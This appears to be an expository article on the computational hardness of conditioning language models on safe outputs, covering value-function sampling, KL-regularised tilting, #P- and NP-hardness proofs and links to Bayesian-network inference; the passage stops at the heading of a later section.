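# Computational limits on conditioning generative models to behave safely

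## What does it mean to condition a generative model on good behaviour?

A generative model is a program that assigns probabilities to outputs such as texts or images, and can draw outputs at random according to those probabilities. Large language models are the best-known kind. Developers train one to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model that will continue a recipe, a court ruling or a ransom note. One can think of an AI assistant as this base model conditioned on good behaviour, which means restricting it to the texts a helpful and harmless assistant would have written and leaving their relative probabilities unchanged.

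*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model with a suitable prompt as a predictive model that developers have "conditioned (in the sense of probability distributions)". Several proposals for building safe AI rely on the same idea. Conditioning is a precise mathematical operation, and the computation it takes depends heavily on what one conditions on. Most of what follows comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require, and from cryptography, which makes use of computationally hard problems.

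### Outputs, tests and proportions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write an output as x = x_1 x_2 … x_n, write x_<i for the tokens before position i, and x_≤i for the same tokens together with x_i. An autoregressive model builds an output one token at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the tokens so far. By the chain rule of probability, the whole output then has probability

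p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_<n).

Here p is the base model. Pachet and Roy (2026) observe in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that this product makes the model look computationally simple, and for ordinary generation it is. One draws a token, appends it, and repeats until the model produces its end marker.

Now add a predicate G, a yes-or-no test on a complete output, such as "contains no dangerous advice". The acceptance probability is the chance that an output of the base model passes:

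Z = Σ p(x) · 1[G(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs and 1[G(x)] equals 1 if x passes and 0 if it fails. The conditional distribution is

p(x | G) = p(x) · 1[G(x)] / Z.

Conditioning sets the probability of every failing output to zero and multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/Z. If one passing text was three times as likely as another before, it still is. Blank replies and gibberish contain no dangerous advice, so they pass too. Keeping the ratios the same prevents them from making up most of the conditioned model's output, because the base model seldom produced them.

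### The exact next-token rule

To draw from p(x | G) one token at a time, a sampler must account for how each token changes the probability that the finished output passes. The value function V(x_<i) is the probability that the base model, continuing from x_<i, produces an output that passes.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The base model opens with x_≤i and goes on to pass with probability p(x_≤i) · V(x_≤i). It opens with x_<i and goes on to pass with probability p(x_<i) · V(x_<i). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

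p(x_i | x_<i, G) = p(x_i | x_<i) · V(x_≤i) / V(x_<i).

The rule scales the base model's probability for each token by how much that token raises or lowers the chance of passing. V equals Z before the first token and, after the last, equals 1 if the text passes the test and 0 if it fails. When the rule is multiplied over all positions, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving p(x) · 1[G(x)] / Z, the conditional probability of x. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of the same rule and concludes that exact sampling is efficient when the true V is available.

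V is hard to compute because it sums over every way the text could continue. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 500 tokens still to come, there are 10^2,500 continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues note that evaluating V is typically intractable, so practitioners use heuristics or train approximations to it.

Some conditions avoid the problem altogether. Suppose G requires only that the output begin with a certain string u. Once u is in place, V stays at 1, so the ratio in the rule is always 1 and the conditioned model is the base model continuing from u. This is prefix conditioning, which is what a prompt does, and it takes no more computation than ordinary generation. Pachet and Roy extend the point to any condition that depends only on a bounded opening stretch of the output.

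Event conditioning concerns a property of the whole output, which may not be determined until the output ends. Pachet and Roy's examples from verse are a line of exactly twelve syllables and a final word that rhymes with "time". "Contains no dangerous advice" is also such a condition, since a reply can be harmless for four hundred tokens and then give dangerous advice.

Conditioning a model to be good can mean conditioning on a prefix or on the event that its output is good, and the two are easily confused. Marks and colleagues cite an early assistant made by prefix conditioning, with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant placed before the user's request. The prefix makes helpful continuations more probable, to the extent that the training documents support that inference, but leaves some probability on harmful ones. Conditioning on the event removes harmful continuations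 by definition, but takes more computation than sampling from a prompt.

### Why forcing a safe ending is different

A toy model with two-part outputs makes the role of V concrete. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. An ending follows, and it is safe with probability 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B. So V(A) = 0.2, V(B) = 0.8, and

Z = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The next-token rule gives P(A | safe) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. Conditioning on safety therefore shifts probability towards B at the first token, before anything unsafe could have happened.

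A procedure that takes less computation lets the model write as usual and intervenes only where a token would break the rule. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes the common version, called local constraining. At each step, this method sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid output impossible, then rescales the rest to sum to one. In the toy model, both A and B can still lead to a safe ending, so the first step leaves their probabilities unchanged, with A at 0.9. The second step removes the unsafe endings.

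| Output | Base model | Conditioned on safe | Safe ending forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then safe | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| A, then unsafe | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then safe | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| B, then unsafe | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures always produce safe outputs, but with different probabilities. Conditioning multiplies the probability of both safe outputs by the same factor, 1/0.26 or about 3.8. Forcing multiplies the probability of the safe output after A by 5 and that of the safe output after B by only 1.25, so the largest increase goes to the output whose opening was least likely to be followed by a safe ending. In real text, an opening such as "Sure, here is how to do it" would keep its usual frequency but be followed by an ending that hardly fits it. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about a ban on a single word. Deleting the word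 at every step always satisfies the ban, but the resulting distribution is very different from the conditional one. Pachet and Roy call such distortion a hidden bias because it comes from the sampling procedure and would exist even if the training data were perfect.

A standard measure of this distortion is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the output begins with A with probability 0.90 under forcing and 0.69 under conditioning, and no event shows a larger gap, so the distance is about 0.21. This measure is useful for safety because if a sampler is within 0.01 of its target in total variation, then any kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, is at most one percentage point more likely under the sampler than under the target.

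### The soft version

Good behaviour often comes in degrees. Developers then use a reward r(x), a number that scores the output, in place of a pass or fail, and train the model to earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. They measure "too far" with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the output's probability under q divided by its probability under p. It is zero only if q and p are the same, and infinite if some output has positive probability under q but zero probability under p. It is not symmetric, so KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) generally differ.

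KL also gives a reason to prefer conditioning to other ways of enforcing a test. For any distribution q confined to passing outputs, a line of algebra gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | G)) + log(1/Z).

The first term is zero when q is the conditional distribution and positive otherwise, and the second term does not depend on q. The conditional distribution is therefore closer to the base model than any other distribution that always passes the test. In the toy model, its divergence from the base model is 1.35 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.47 for forcing.

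With a reward, the training objective is to choose the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over draws from q and β > 0 sets the price of departing from the base model. The solution is the tilted distribution

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z_β, with Z_β = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Since r(x) = β · log exp(r(x)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the objective becomes

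−β · Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / [p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is Z_β · p_β(x). Substituting it gives

β · log Z_β − β · KL(q ‖ p_β).

The first term is fixed. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at q = p_β, so only p_β maximizes the objective. The maximum score is β · log Z_β, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) also derives, under the condition that Z_β is finite. This condition always holds when rewards have an upper limit. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The result is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

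The proof also shows that any q falls short of the best score by exactly β · KL(q ‖ p_β). Rohatgi and colleagues point out that nearly maximizing this objective is therefore the same problem as sampling nearly from the tilted distribution, so a result about the difficulty of one applies to the other.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Hard conditioning is the case where the evidence has weight 1 for passing outputs and 0 for failing ones. A reward of 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones has a weaker effect. In the toy model, it raises the probability of a safe output from 0.26 to about 0.49 at β = 1 and to about 0.98 at β = 0.2, but never to 1. The split among safe outputs stays at 0.69 to 0.31 because they all have the same reward.

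The next-token rule also holds after this change if V(x_<i) now means the expected value of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's continuations. Sampling still requires looking ahead to the end of the text.

### Four different tasks

People use "conditioning" loosely for at least four computational tasks. A more detailed version of the toy model helps distinguish them. In this version, there are eighteen different safe endings after A, each with an overall probability of 0.01, and one after B, with an overall probability of 0.08.

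- Finding one passing output: any of the nineteen safe texts is a correct answer.
- Sampling in the right proportions: about 69% of draws should begin with A, spread evenly over its eighteen safe texts, and about 31% should be the one safe text that begins with B.
- Computing Z: the answer is 0.26.
- Finding the likeliest passing output: the answer is the text beginning with B, at 0.08, although more than two-thirds of correct samples begin with A.

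An exact sampler also solves the first task, finding an output that passes the test, because every output it draws passes. But a program that can find a passing output can't necessarily sample from the conditioned model. For most tests of harmlessness, a passing output is easy to find, such as a flat refusal, and a program that always returned it would be safe but useless. Treating an assistant as a conditioned model therefore requires sampling, not just finding one output that passes.

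Sampling does not obviously require knowing Z, the probability that an output of the base model passes. One can draw from the base model until an output passes, and that output has the right distribution even if nobody ever learns Z. However, a method that reports the exact conditional probability p(x | G) of even one passing output x also gives Z, because Z = p(x) / p(x | G).

The most likely output is a poor substitute for a sample, as the toy model shows, and treating it as one can hurt performance. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which algorithms designed to maximise reward, given the true value function, earn less reward than algorithms designed to sample.

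### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not any such algorithm can find one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

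If the test G runs fast, deciding whether a base model has any passing output of a given length is an NP problem, because a single passing output proves that the answer is yes. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would mean that any solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. Fortnow believes that P does not equal NP and does not expect to live to see a proof.

In the absence of a proof, theorists compare problems by reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. The standard starting point is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT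 is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives this as a main reason to believe that P and NP differ.

An NP-hard problem need not take exponential time, although many people use the term that way. Since October 2026, that usage has been wrong for the central example, 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in the number n of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that it is false. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, which grows more slowly than any true exponential and faster than any polynomial. This changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated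 that the faster of OpenAI's two versions is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means there is one, and it can be much harder. For example, it is easy to match workers to jobs they can do, but counting the possible matchings amounts to computing the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers, which is as hard as any problem in #P.

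The acceptance probability Z is a weighted count of this sort. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explicitly treats computing Z as weighted model counting, summing the probabilities of all sequences that satisfy the constraint. Pachet and Roy prove that computing Z exactly is #P-hard for autoregressive models in general, and that finding the most likely output is NP-hard.

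Nobody has proved that #P or NP contains problems that can't be solved in polynomial time. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP could be confused with such a result, but it shows only that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that ordinary programs may be more powerful than such sequences, and that the question is still open for them.

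Samplers make random choices, so the relevant standard of efficiency is randomised polynomial time. The algorithm may flip coins and may err with some small probability on any input, but it must finish in polynomially many steps. Randomness can help a good deal. For example, one can test whether a complicated algebraic expression is identically zero by substituting random numbers and checking whether the result is zero. Randomness also helps estimate Z when Z is not too small. A thousand draws from the toy model would almost always estimate its Z of 0.26 to within 0.05, and #P-hardness does not rule this out, because it concerns the exact value. If Z were one in a billion, a thousand draws would almost certainly contain no passing output, and the estimate would be zero. Because randomness can help, hardness results for sampling usually state that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm exists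 unless every problem in NP has one.

All of these hardness notions concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but the instances that arise in practice may still be easy. Computational Complexity allows that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers and neural networks that handle the problems people care about.

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, because a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys is useless. They therefore rely on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but any randomised polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems to be hard. No one has proved that one-way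 functions exist, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

Particular candidate one-way functions can also fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. Results that assume only that some one-way function exists still hold if any one candidate is broken.

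Suppose the base model writes a random string x, and the test checks whether f(x) equals a given value y, where f is a one-way function from cryptography. Sampling from the model conditioned on passing the test then means finding an input that f maps to y, which a one-way function is supposed to prevent.

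## Can a language model be conditioned exactly, or nearly so?

With a one-way function, the test makes conditioning hard, but the model can also be the source of the difficulty. Pachet and Roy describe a small artificial language model that is easy to run, yet conditioning it on the length of its output amounts to solving SAT.

### A length test that counts solutions

Their result concerns models that have a short description and whose next-token probabilities a program can compute exactly in polynomial time. The description has to be part of the input. For one fixed model and one fixed length, Z is a single number, so there would be no growing family of problems whose difficulty one could measure. (A single model could serve as well if it read the formula from its prompt.)

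For a formula φ with m variables, v_1 to v_m, the model built from φ uses five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens b_0 and b_1, and an end marker. It generates text in three steps.

1. In each of the first m positions it writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, whatever came before. These bits form a random truth assignment, with 1 for true.
2. If the assignment makes φ true, the model writes the end marker.
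3. If the assignment makes φ false, the model writes b_0 or b_1 with probability 1/2 each, and then the end marker.

Each step is fast because checking an assignment only requires plugging it into the formula. An output, including its end marker, has m + 1 tokens if the assignment satisfies the formula and m + 2 tokens otherwise.

Now let the predicate G be "the output has length m + 1". Every assignment has probability 2^−m, so

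Z = #SAT(φ) / 2^m,

where #SAT(φ) is the number of assignments that make φ true. Consider, for example, the formula (v_1 or v_2) and (not v_1 or v_3).

| Assignments (v_1 v_2 v_3) | Formula | Length | Probability of each output | Number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010, 011, 101, 111 | true | 4 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 000, 001, 100, 110 | false | 5 | 1/16 | 8 |

Four of the eight assignments pass, so Z = 4/8 = 0.5. Anyone who could compute Z for every model of this kind could multiply it by 2^m to get the number of satisfying assignments. Counting those is #P-hard, so computing Z is too.

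The filler tokens matter for a different task, finding the most likely output. They split the probability of each failing assignment equally between two outputs, so each has probability 2^−(m+1), half that of an output with a satisfying assignment. If φ has a satisfying assignment, the most likely output therefore contains one, so token m + 1 of that output shows whether φ is satisfiable. Finding a model's most likely output is thus NP-hard even with no condition on the output.

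The example also shows how a sampler that works one token at a time can fail. After the opening 0, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. But no satisfying assignment begins 00, because the first clause needs v_1 or v_2 to be true. So V(00) = 0 and V(01) = 1, and the conditioned model must always write 1 here. The base model's next-token probabilities don't indicate this. A decoder that tracks only the length would allow 00, write a third bit, and then find that the model gives the end marker probability zero. With three variables, a sampler can avoid such dead ends by trying all eight assignments, but with 300 variables there are 2^300 assignments, which is too many to try.

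Pachet and Roy extend the result to verse and to filling gaps. If every token counts as one syllable, a line of exactly K syllables is an output of K tokens. Filling a gap between a given beginning and ending becomes the length problem when the beginning is empty and the ending is the end marker.

### Sampling takes less than counting

The #P-hardness result applies to computing Z, and therefore to any sampler that computes the exact value function V at each step, since V before the first token equals Z. It does not apply to samplers that compute neither, such as one that draws from the base model until an output passes. In the three-variable example, this sampler needs two draws on average. Pachet and Roy state their corollary for left-to-right renormalisation, but their abstract describes exact conditioning as intractable in general. That broader claim is also true, but it follows from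 NP-hardness, not from the counting argument.

An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any SAT question in one step. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that a randomised polynomial-time procedure with such an oracle can draw solutions of any NP problem with nearly equal probabilities. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) gives a procedure that makes the probabilities exactly equal, using the same oracle and still running in polynomial time.

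The procedure works on solutions written as n-bit strings. If there are at most 2n² solutions, it lists them all, using the oracle to find them bit by bit, and picks one at random. Otherwise it proceeds as follows.

1. It picks a random hash function, which assigns every string to one of many cells, with the number of cells chosen so that each should receive about n² solutions. The oracle confirms that no cell holds 2n² or more.
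2. It picks a cell at random and lists the solutions in it. Call their number s.
3. It picks a random number j between 1 and 2n². If j is at most s, it outputs the j-th solution on the list. Otherwise it reports failure, and one runs it again.

The third step gives every solution the same chance of coming up in a given attempt, however many others share its cell. That chance is 1/(2n²) divided by the number of cells. Without this step, solutions in sparse cells would come up too often. Bellare and colleagues prove that the chance of failure stays below a constant less than 1, so a few repetitions almost always suffice.

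A language model's outputs are not equally likely, but the theorem still applies to the coin flips that generate them. Suppose the model turns a string of fair coin flips into a text. Count a string of flips as a solution if its text passes G. The probability of a text is the share of coin strings that produce it, so the text produced by a uniformly random solution has exactly the conditional distribution p(x | G).

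Exact conditioning is therefore no harder than SAT for an algorithm that can use randomness and make a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. Exact counting is very probably harder. An efficient program for counting solutions could be used to solve efficiently every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that the problems randomised algorithms can solve with an NP oracle are fairly low in that hierarchy. If exact sampling were as hard as exact counting, the hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels, which few theorists expect.

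### Approximate sampling is hard too

A distribution close to p(x | G) would be good enough for most developers' purposes. Suppose a fast sampler came within total variation distance 1/3 of p(x | G) for every model and test. Samples from p(x | G) always pass the test, and the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most 1/3, so the sampler's outputs would pass with probability at least 2/3.

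We can decide SAT, with very little chance of error, by running this sampler ten times on Pachet and Roy's model and checking whether any resulting assignment satisfies φ. If φ has a satisfying assignment, the probability that all ten runs fail to find one is at most (1/3)^10, about one in 59,000. If φ has none, the conditional distribution does not exist and the sampler may output anything, but no output will satisfy φ. Such a sampler therefore cannot exist unless every problem in NP has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

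The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 1/3. At a distance of 0.999, the sampler would still pass once in a thousand runs, and the probability that seven thousand runs all fail would be below 0.1%. The argument doesn't apply only if the guarantee is so weak that it lets the sampler almost never pass.

Conditioning remains hard even when a passing output is easy to find, as in tests of harmlessness, which a refusal always passes. Suppose the model writes only a refusal with probability 4^−m and otherwise writes as before, and G accepts refusals as well as outputs of length m + 1. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the conditioned model always refuses. If φ has at least one, each satisfying assignment is about 2^m times as probable as a refusal, so refusals make up at most a fraction 2^−m of the conditioned model's output. In the three-variable example they make up 2/65, or about 3%. When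 φ is satisfiable, a sampler within distance 1/3 would therefore have to produce satisfying assignments with probability at least 2/3 − 2^−m, so it would again solve SAT.

The refusal in this construction is extraordinarily rare. If the base model refused once in a thousand outputs, Z would be at least 0.001, and one could sample exactly by drawing at most about a thousand outputs on average and keeping the first that passes. The hardness therefore depends on passing outputs being rare in total. It also comes from formulas chosen to be difficult, so it does not settle whether typical cases are hard. Training a new model to imitate p(x | G) does not avoid the problem in general. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, describe distributions that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient token-by-token model without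 hidden memory can reproduce, however it is trained.

### Simple models, simple tests

In Pachet and Roy's construction, the test is trivial and the model contains the formula. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove hardness for two other arrangements. They require only one output that passes the test and has positive probability under the base model. An exact sample meets both conditions, so their hardness results apply to exact sampling too.

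One of their theorems uses a model that writes D independent fair bits, so all the difficulty is in the test, which comes from the knapsack problem. Given whole-number weights X_1 to X_D and a target c, an output s passes if the weights at the positions where s has a 1 add up to c. With weights 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, the outputs 1001 and 1110 pass, because 3 + 13 = 16 and 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. Checking an output takes a few additions, but finding one that passes solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. This translation is the whole proof, and it works for any base model that gives every string positive probability, since then any string with the right sum counts as an answer. The hard instances need weights with many digits, because a table of all reachable sums solves the problem quickly when the weights are small.

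Their other theorem uses an easy test and a model that is easy to describe if you know its hidden string. The model writes D bits, and an output passes if it contains an even number of 1s. The first D − 1 bits are fair coin flips. If they match the hidden string ŝ, the last bit makes the number of 1s even. Otherwise, the last bit makes it odd. For D = 3 and ŝ = 10, the possible outputs are 001, 010, 111 and 101, and only 101 passes. The string 000 would also pass, but the model never produces it.

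The algorithm may be given all this except ŝ, and it can get information about the model only by submitting a prefix and receiving one next token. A prefix shorter than D − 1 bits returns a fair coin flip, which contains no information about ŝ. A prefix of D − 1 bits other than ŝ rules out only that string. The algorithm therefore has to search through the 2^(D−1) candidates. To extend this from deterministic to randomised algorithms, Botta and colleagues use Yao's minimax lemma. It implies that any randomised algorithm, at its worst ŝ, needs at least as many queries on average as the best deterministic algorithm needs on average over random choices of ŝ.

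They give the bound as 2^(D−1) expected calls. This seems twice as large as it should be, because a search in random order finds ŝ halfway through on average. The difference hardly matters, since even for outputs of only 101 bits, half the bound is about 6 × 10^29 calls, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion calls per second.

The parity result does not depend on P ≠ NP, and it holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power between calls to the model. But it applies only to algorithms that treat the model as a black box. A developer with the model's weights could in principle read ŝ from them, so the knapsack result is the relevant one for that developer. Botta and colleagues defend the black-box assumption by arguing that language models often behave unpredictably on unlikely outputs, especially long ones, so querying them is the only way to find out how they behave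 there. The assumption is reasonable for methods that only call the model and score its outputs. Both obstacles disappear if the algorithm can also consult a perfect judge of unfinished outputs, though such a judge may itself be hard to build.

### Additive and relative error

It may seem odd that Z is so hard to compute when one can estimate it by drawing outputs and counting how many pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the number of draws required. The share of passing outputs is within ε of Z with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of draws N satisfies

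N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An estimate within ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,450 draws. This number does not depend on the length of the outputs or the size of the vocabulary, and it is the same for any model, including Pachet and Roy's.

This guarantee is additive, meaning that it limits the difference between the estimate and Z, whereas a relative guarantee limits their ratio. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) defines a relative approximation as one between Z/(1 + ε) and Z · (1 + ε). Such an estimate must be exactly zero if Z is zero and positive if Z is positive. So a relative estimate of Z in Pachet and Roy's model is enough to tell whether φ has a satisfying assignment, even if it is only accurate to within a factor of a million. An additive estimate is not enough, because with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, Z is 2^−100, and zero is an excellent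 additive estimate.

Conditioning requires relative accuracy because the next-token rule depends on ratios of V. Suppose the base model opens with A or B with equal probability, and the chance of passing is one in a million after A and three in a million after B. The conditioned model should open with B 75% of the time. Estimates with an additive error of up to 0.01 could be 0.004 for A and 0 for B, and the sampler would then always choose A. Estimates within 10% of the true values would put the probability of B between 71% and 79%.

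Plain sampling can estimate Z to within a given relative error, but the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/Z. An estimate within 10% at 95% confidence takes roughly 384/Z draws when Z is small, or 384 million when Z is one in a million. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, note that the number of draws needed is finite only if the probability is above zero, and that deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard. After a long run of failures, one therefore cannot in general tell whether to continue.

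Chakraborty and colleagues prove that estimating the number of satisfying assignments with a bounded additive error is as hard as counting them exactly. This does not contradict the easy additive estimate of Z, because their error bound is on the count. For a formula with n variables, they allow an error of up to 2^(n/2−2) in the count, which is an error of 2^(−n/2−2) in Z. At n = 100 that is about 2 × 10^−16, far finer than any feasible number of draws could achieve.

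Their proof shows how to recover an exact count from an estimate with this much error, and the method can be applied to the earlier three-variable formula φ. The first step is to add a new variable x and form the formula "if x, then φ", which is true for all eight assignments with x false and for four with x true, twelve in all. The next step is to join two copies of this formula, with separate variables, by "and". The combined formula has 12 × 12 = 144 satisfying assignments. The theorem allows an error of 4, so the estimate lies between 140 and 148, and its square root lies between 11.8 and 12.2. Rounding gives 12, and subtracting 8 gives the exact count, 4. The method works because squaring spreads the possible counts far enough apart that the estimate fits only one of them.

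There is a similar gap in difficulty between exact and approximate answers when one only wants to know whether a probability, such as the chance of a harmful output, exceeds a threshold. In the counting version, deciding exactly whether there are at least c solutions is as hard as counting them, because a binary search over c finds the count with at most n such questions. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the problem becomes much easier, requiring only a small number of SAT questions, if either answer is acceptable when the true count lies between about a quarter of c and c.

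Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that relative estimates also become feasible given answers to SAT questions. Programs called SAT solvers answer many such questions quickly in practice, and Chakraborty and colleagues report approximate counters that handle formulas with almost a million variables. They do not fully explain why such programs do so much better than the worst case, but suggest that the formulas people care about may have helpful structure. A formula describing a language model exactly would be much larger. A model with a billion parameters performs at least a billion multiplications for each token, and the formula would need variables for the result of each multiplication.

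### From samples to counts and back

A method for estimating Z to within a small relative error can be efficiently converted into a method for sampling approximately from p(x | G), and vice versa. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved this for a broad family of problems in which fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Autoregressive models have this property because fixing a prefix leaves an autoregressive model of the remaining text.

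We can estimate Z from samples because Z = p(x) / p(x | G) for any passing output x. The base model gives p(x) directly. To estimate p(x | G), we draw samples from the conditioned model and record the share that begin with the most common first token. We then fix that token, sample again, record the share of the most common second token, and repeat until the output is complete. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of p(x | G). In the three-variable example, half the samples begin with 0, all of those continue with 1, and half of those continue with 0, so the product is 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. The base model gives the output 010 a probability of 1/8, so Z = (1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2, as before.

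This method works even when Z is extremely small, because it never estimates a small number directly. With two possible tokens, the more common one has a share of at least 1/2, which ordinary sampling can estimate with little relative error. To extend the method to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, we only need to encode each token as 17 bits.

Conversely, a program that gives relative estimates of V for any prefix can run the next-token rule. The errors multiply at each step, so they must be small. If every estimate is within 0.01% of the truth, the probability of a 500-token text can be off by about 10%, a factor of (1.0001)^1000. Requiring this accuracy does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, because the estimation procedure needs only polynomially more steps as the permitted error shrinks.

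### Bayesian networks and postselection

Most of these results have forerunners in work on Bayesian networks, which researchers in the 1980s and 1990s hoped to use for tasks such as medical diagnosis. A Bayesian network is a list of variables, each with a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of certain earlier variables, called its parents. One can sample from the network by sampling each variable in order, as an autoregressive model does with tokens. A language model is a Bayesian network in which every token has all earlier tokens as parents and a neural network replaces the tables. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others, such as the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms.

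As Huggins recounts, Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by encoding SAT in a network. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, state the stronger result that it is #P-hard. In 1993 Dagum and Luby showed that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the conditional probabilities in every network, with either additive or relative error, unless every problem in NP has such an algorithm.

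The 18,450 draws estimate Z, the probability of the condition itself. Dagum and Luby's theorem is about probabilities given the condition, which are hard to estimate even with additive error because they are ratios of two numbers that may both be tiny. In the model with the rare refusal, the probability of a refusal given that the output passes is 1 if φ has no satisfying assignment and at most 2^−m if it has one. For all but the smallest formulas, an estimate within 0.4 is enough to tell these cases apart, and so to solve SAT. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, add that a single observed variable, such as a predicate on a language model's output, is enough to make approximation hard. The proofs use networks with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and Dagum and Luby also give a fast algorithm for networks without such extremes.

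Counting often remains intractable when the formulas are restricted. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993; journal version 1996) proves that counting satisfying assignments is intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no negations. Making every variable true satisfies a monotone formula, just as refusing passes a harmlessness test, but this does not help to count the other solutions. Roth also shows that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted classes in the paper. Huggins describes this as a proof that relative approximation is #P-complete, which overstates the result, since an NP oracle suffices for relative approximation.

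Complexity theorists study conditioning as a computing resource under the name postselection. A randomised polynomial-time program with postselection may require some event to occur, however rare, as long as its probability is above zero. Runs in which the event fails to occur are ignored and don't count towards the running time. BPP_path is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a program can answer correctly with probability at least two-thirds among the remaining runs. SAT is in this class because the program can run the model with the rare refusal, require the output to pass, and answer "no" if the output is a refusal and "yes" otherwise. Postselection would therefore allow a program to solve every problem in NP. An ordinary randomised program with an NP oracle could do everything a program with postselection can, because it could use Bellare and colleagues' procedure to draw a random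 string of coin flips for which the required event occurs.

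## Is conditioning hard in typical cases, or only in contrived ones?
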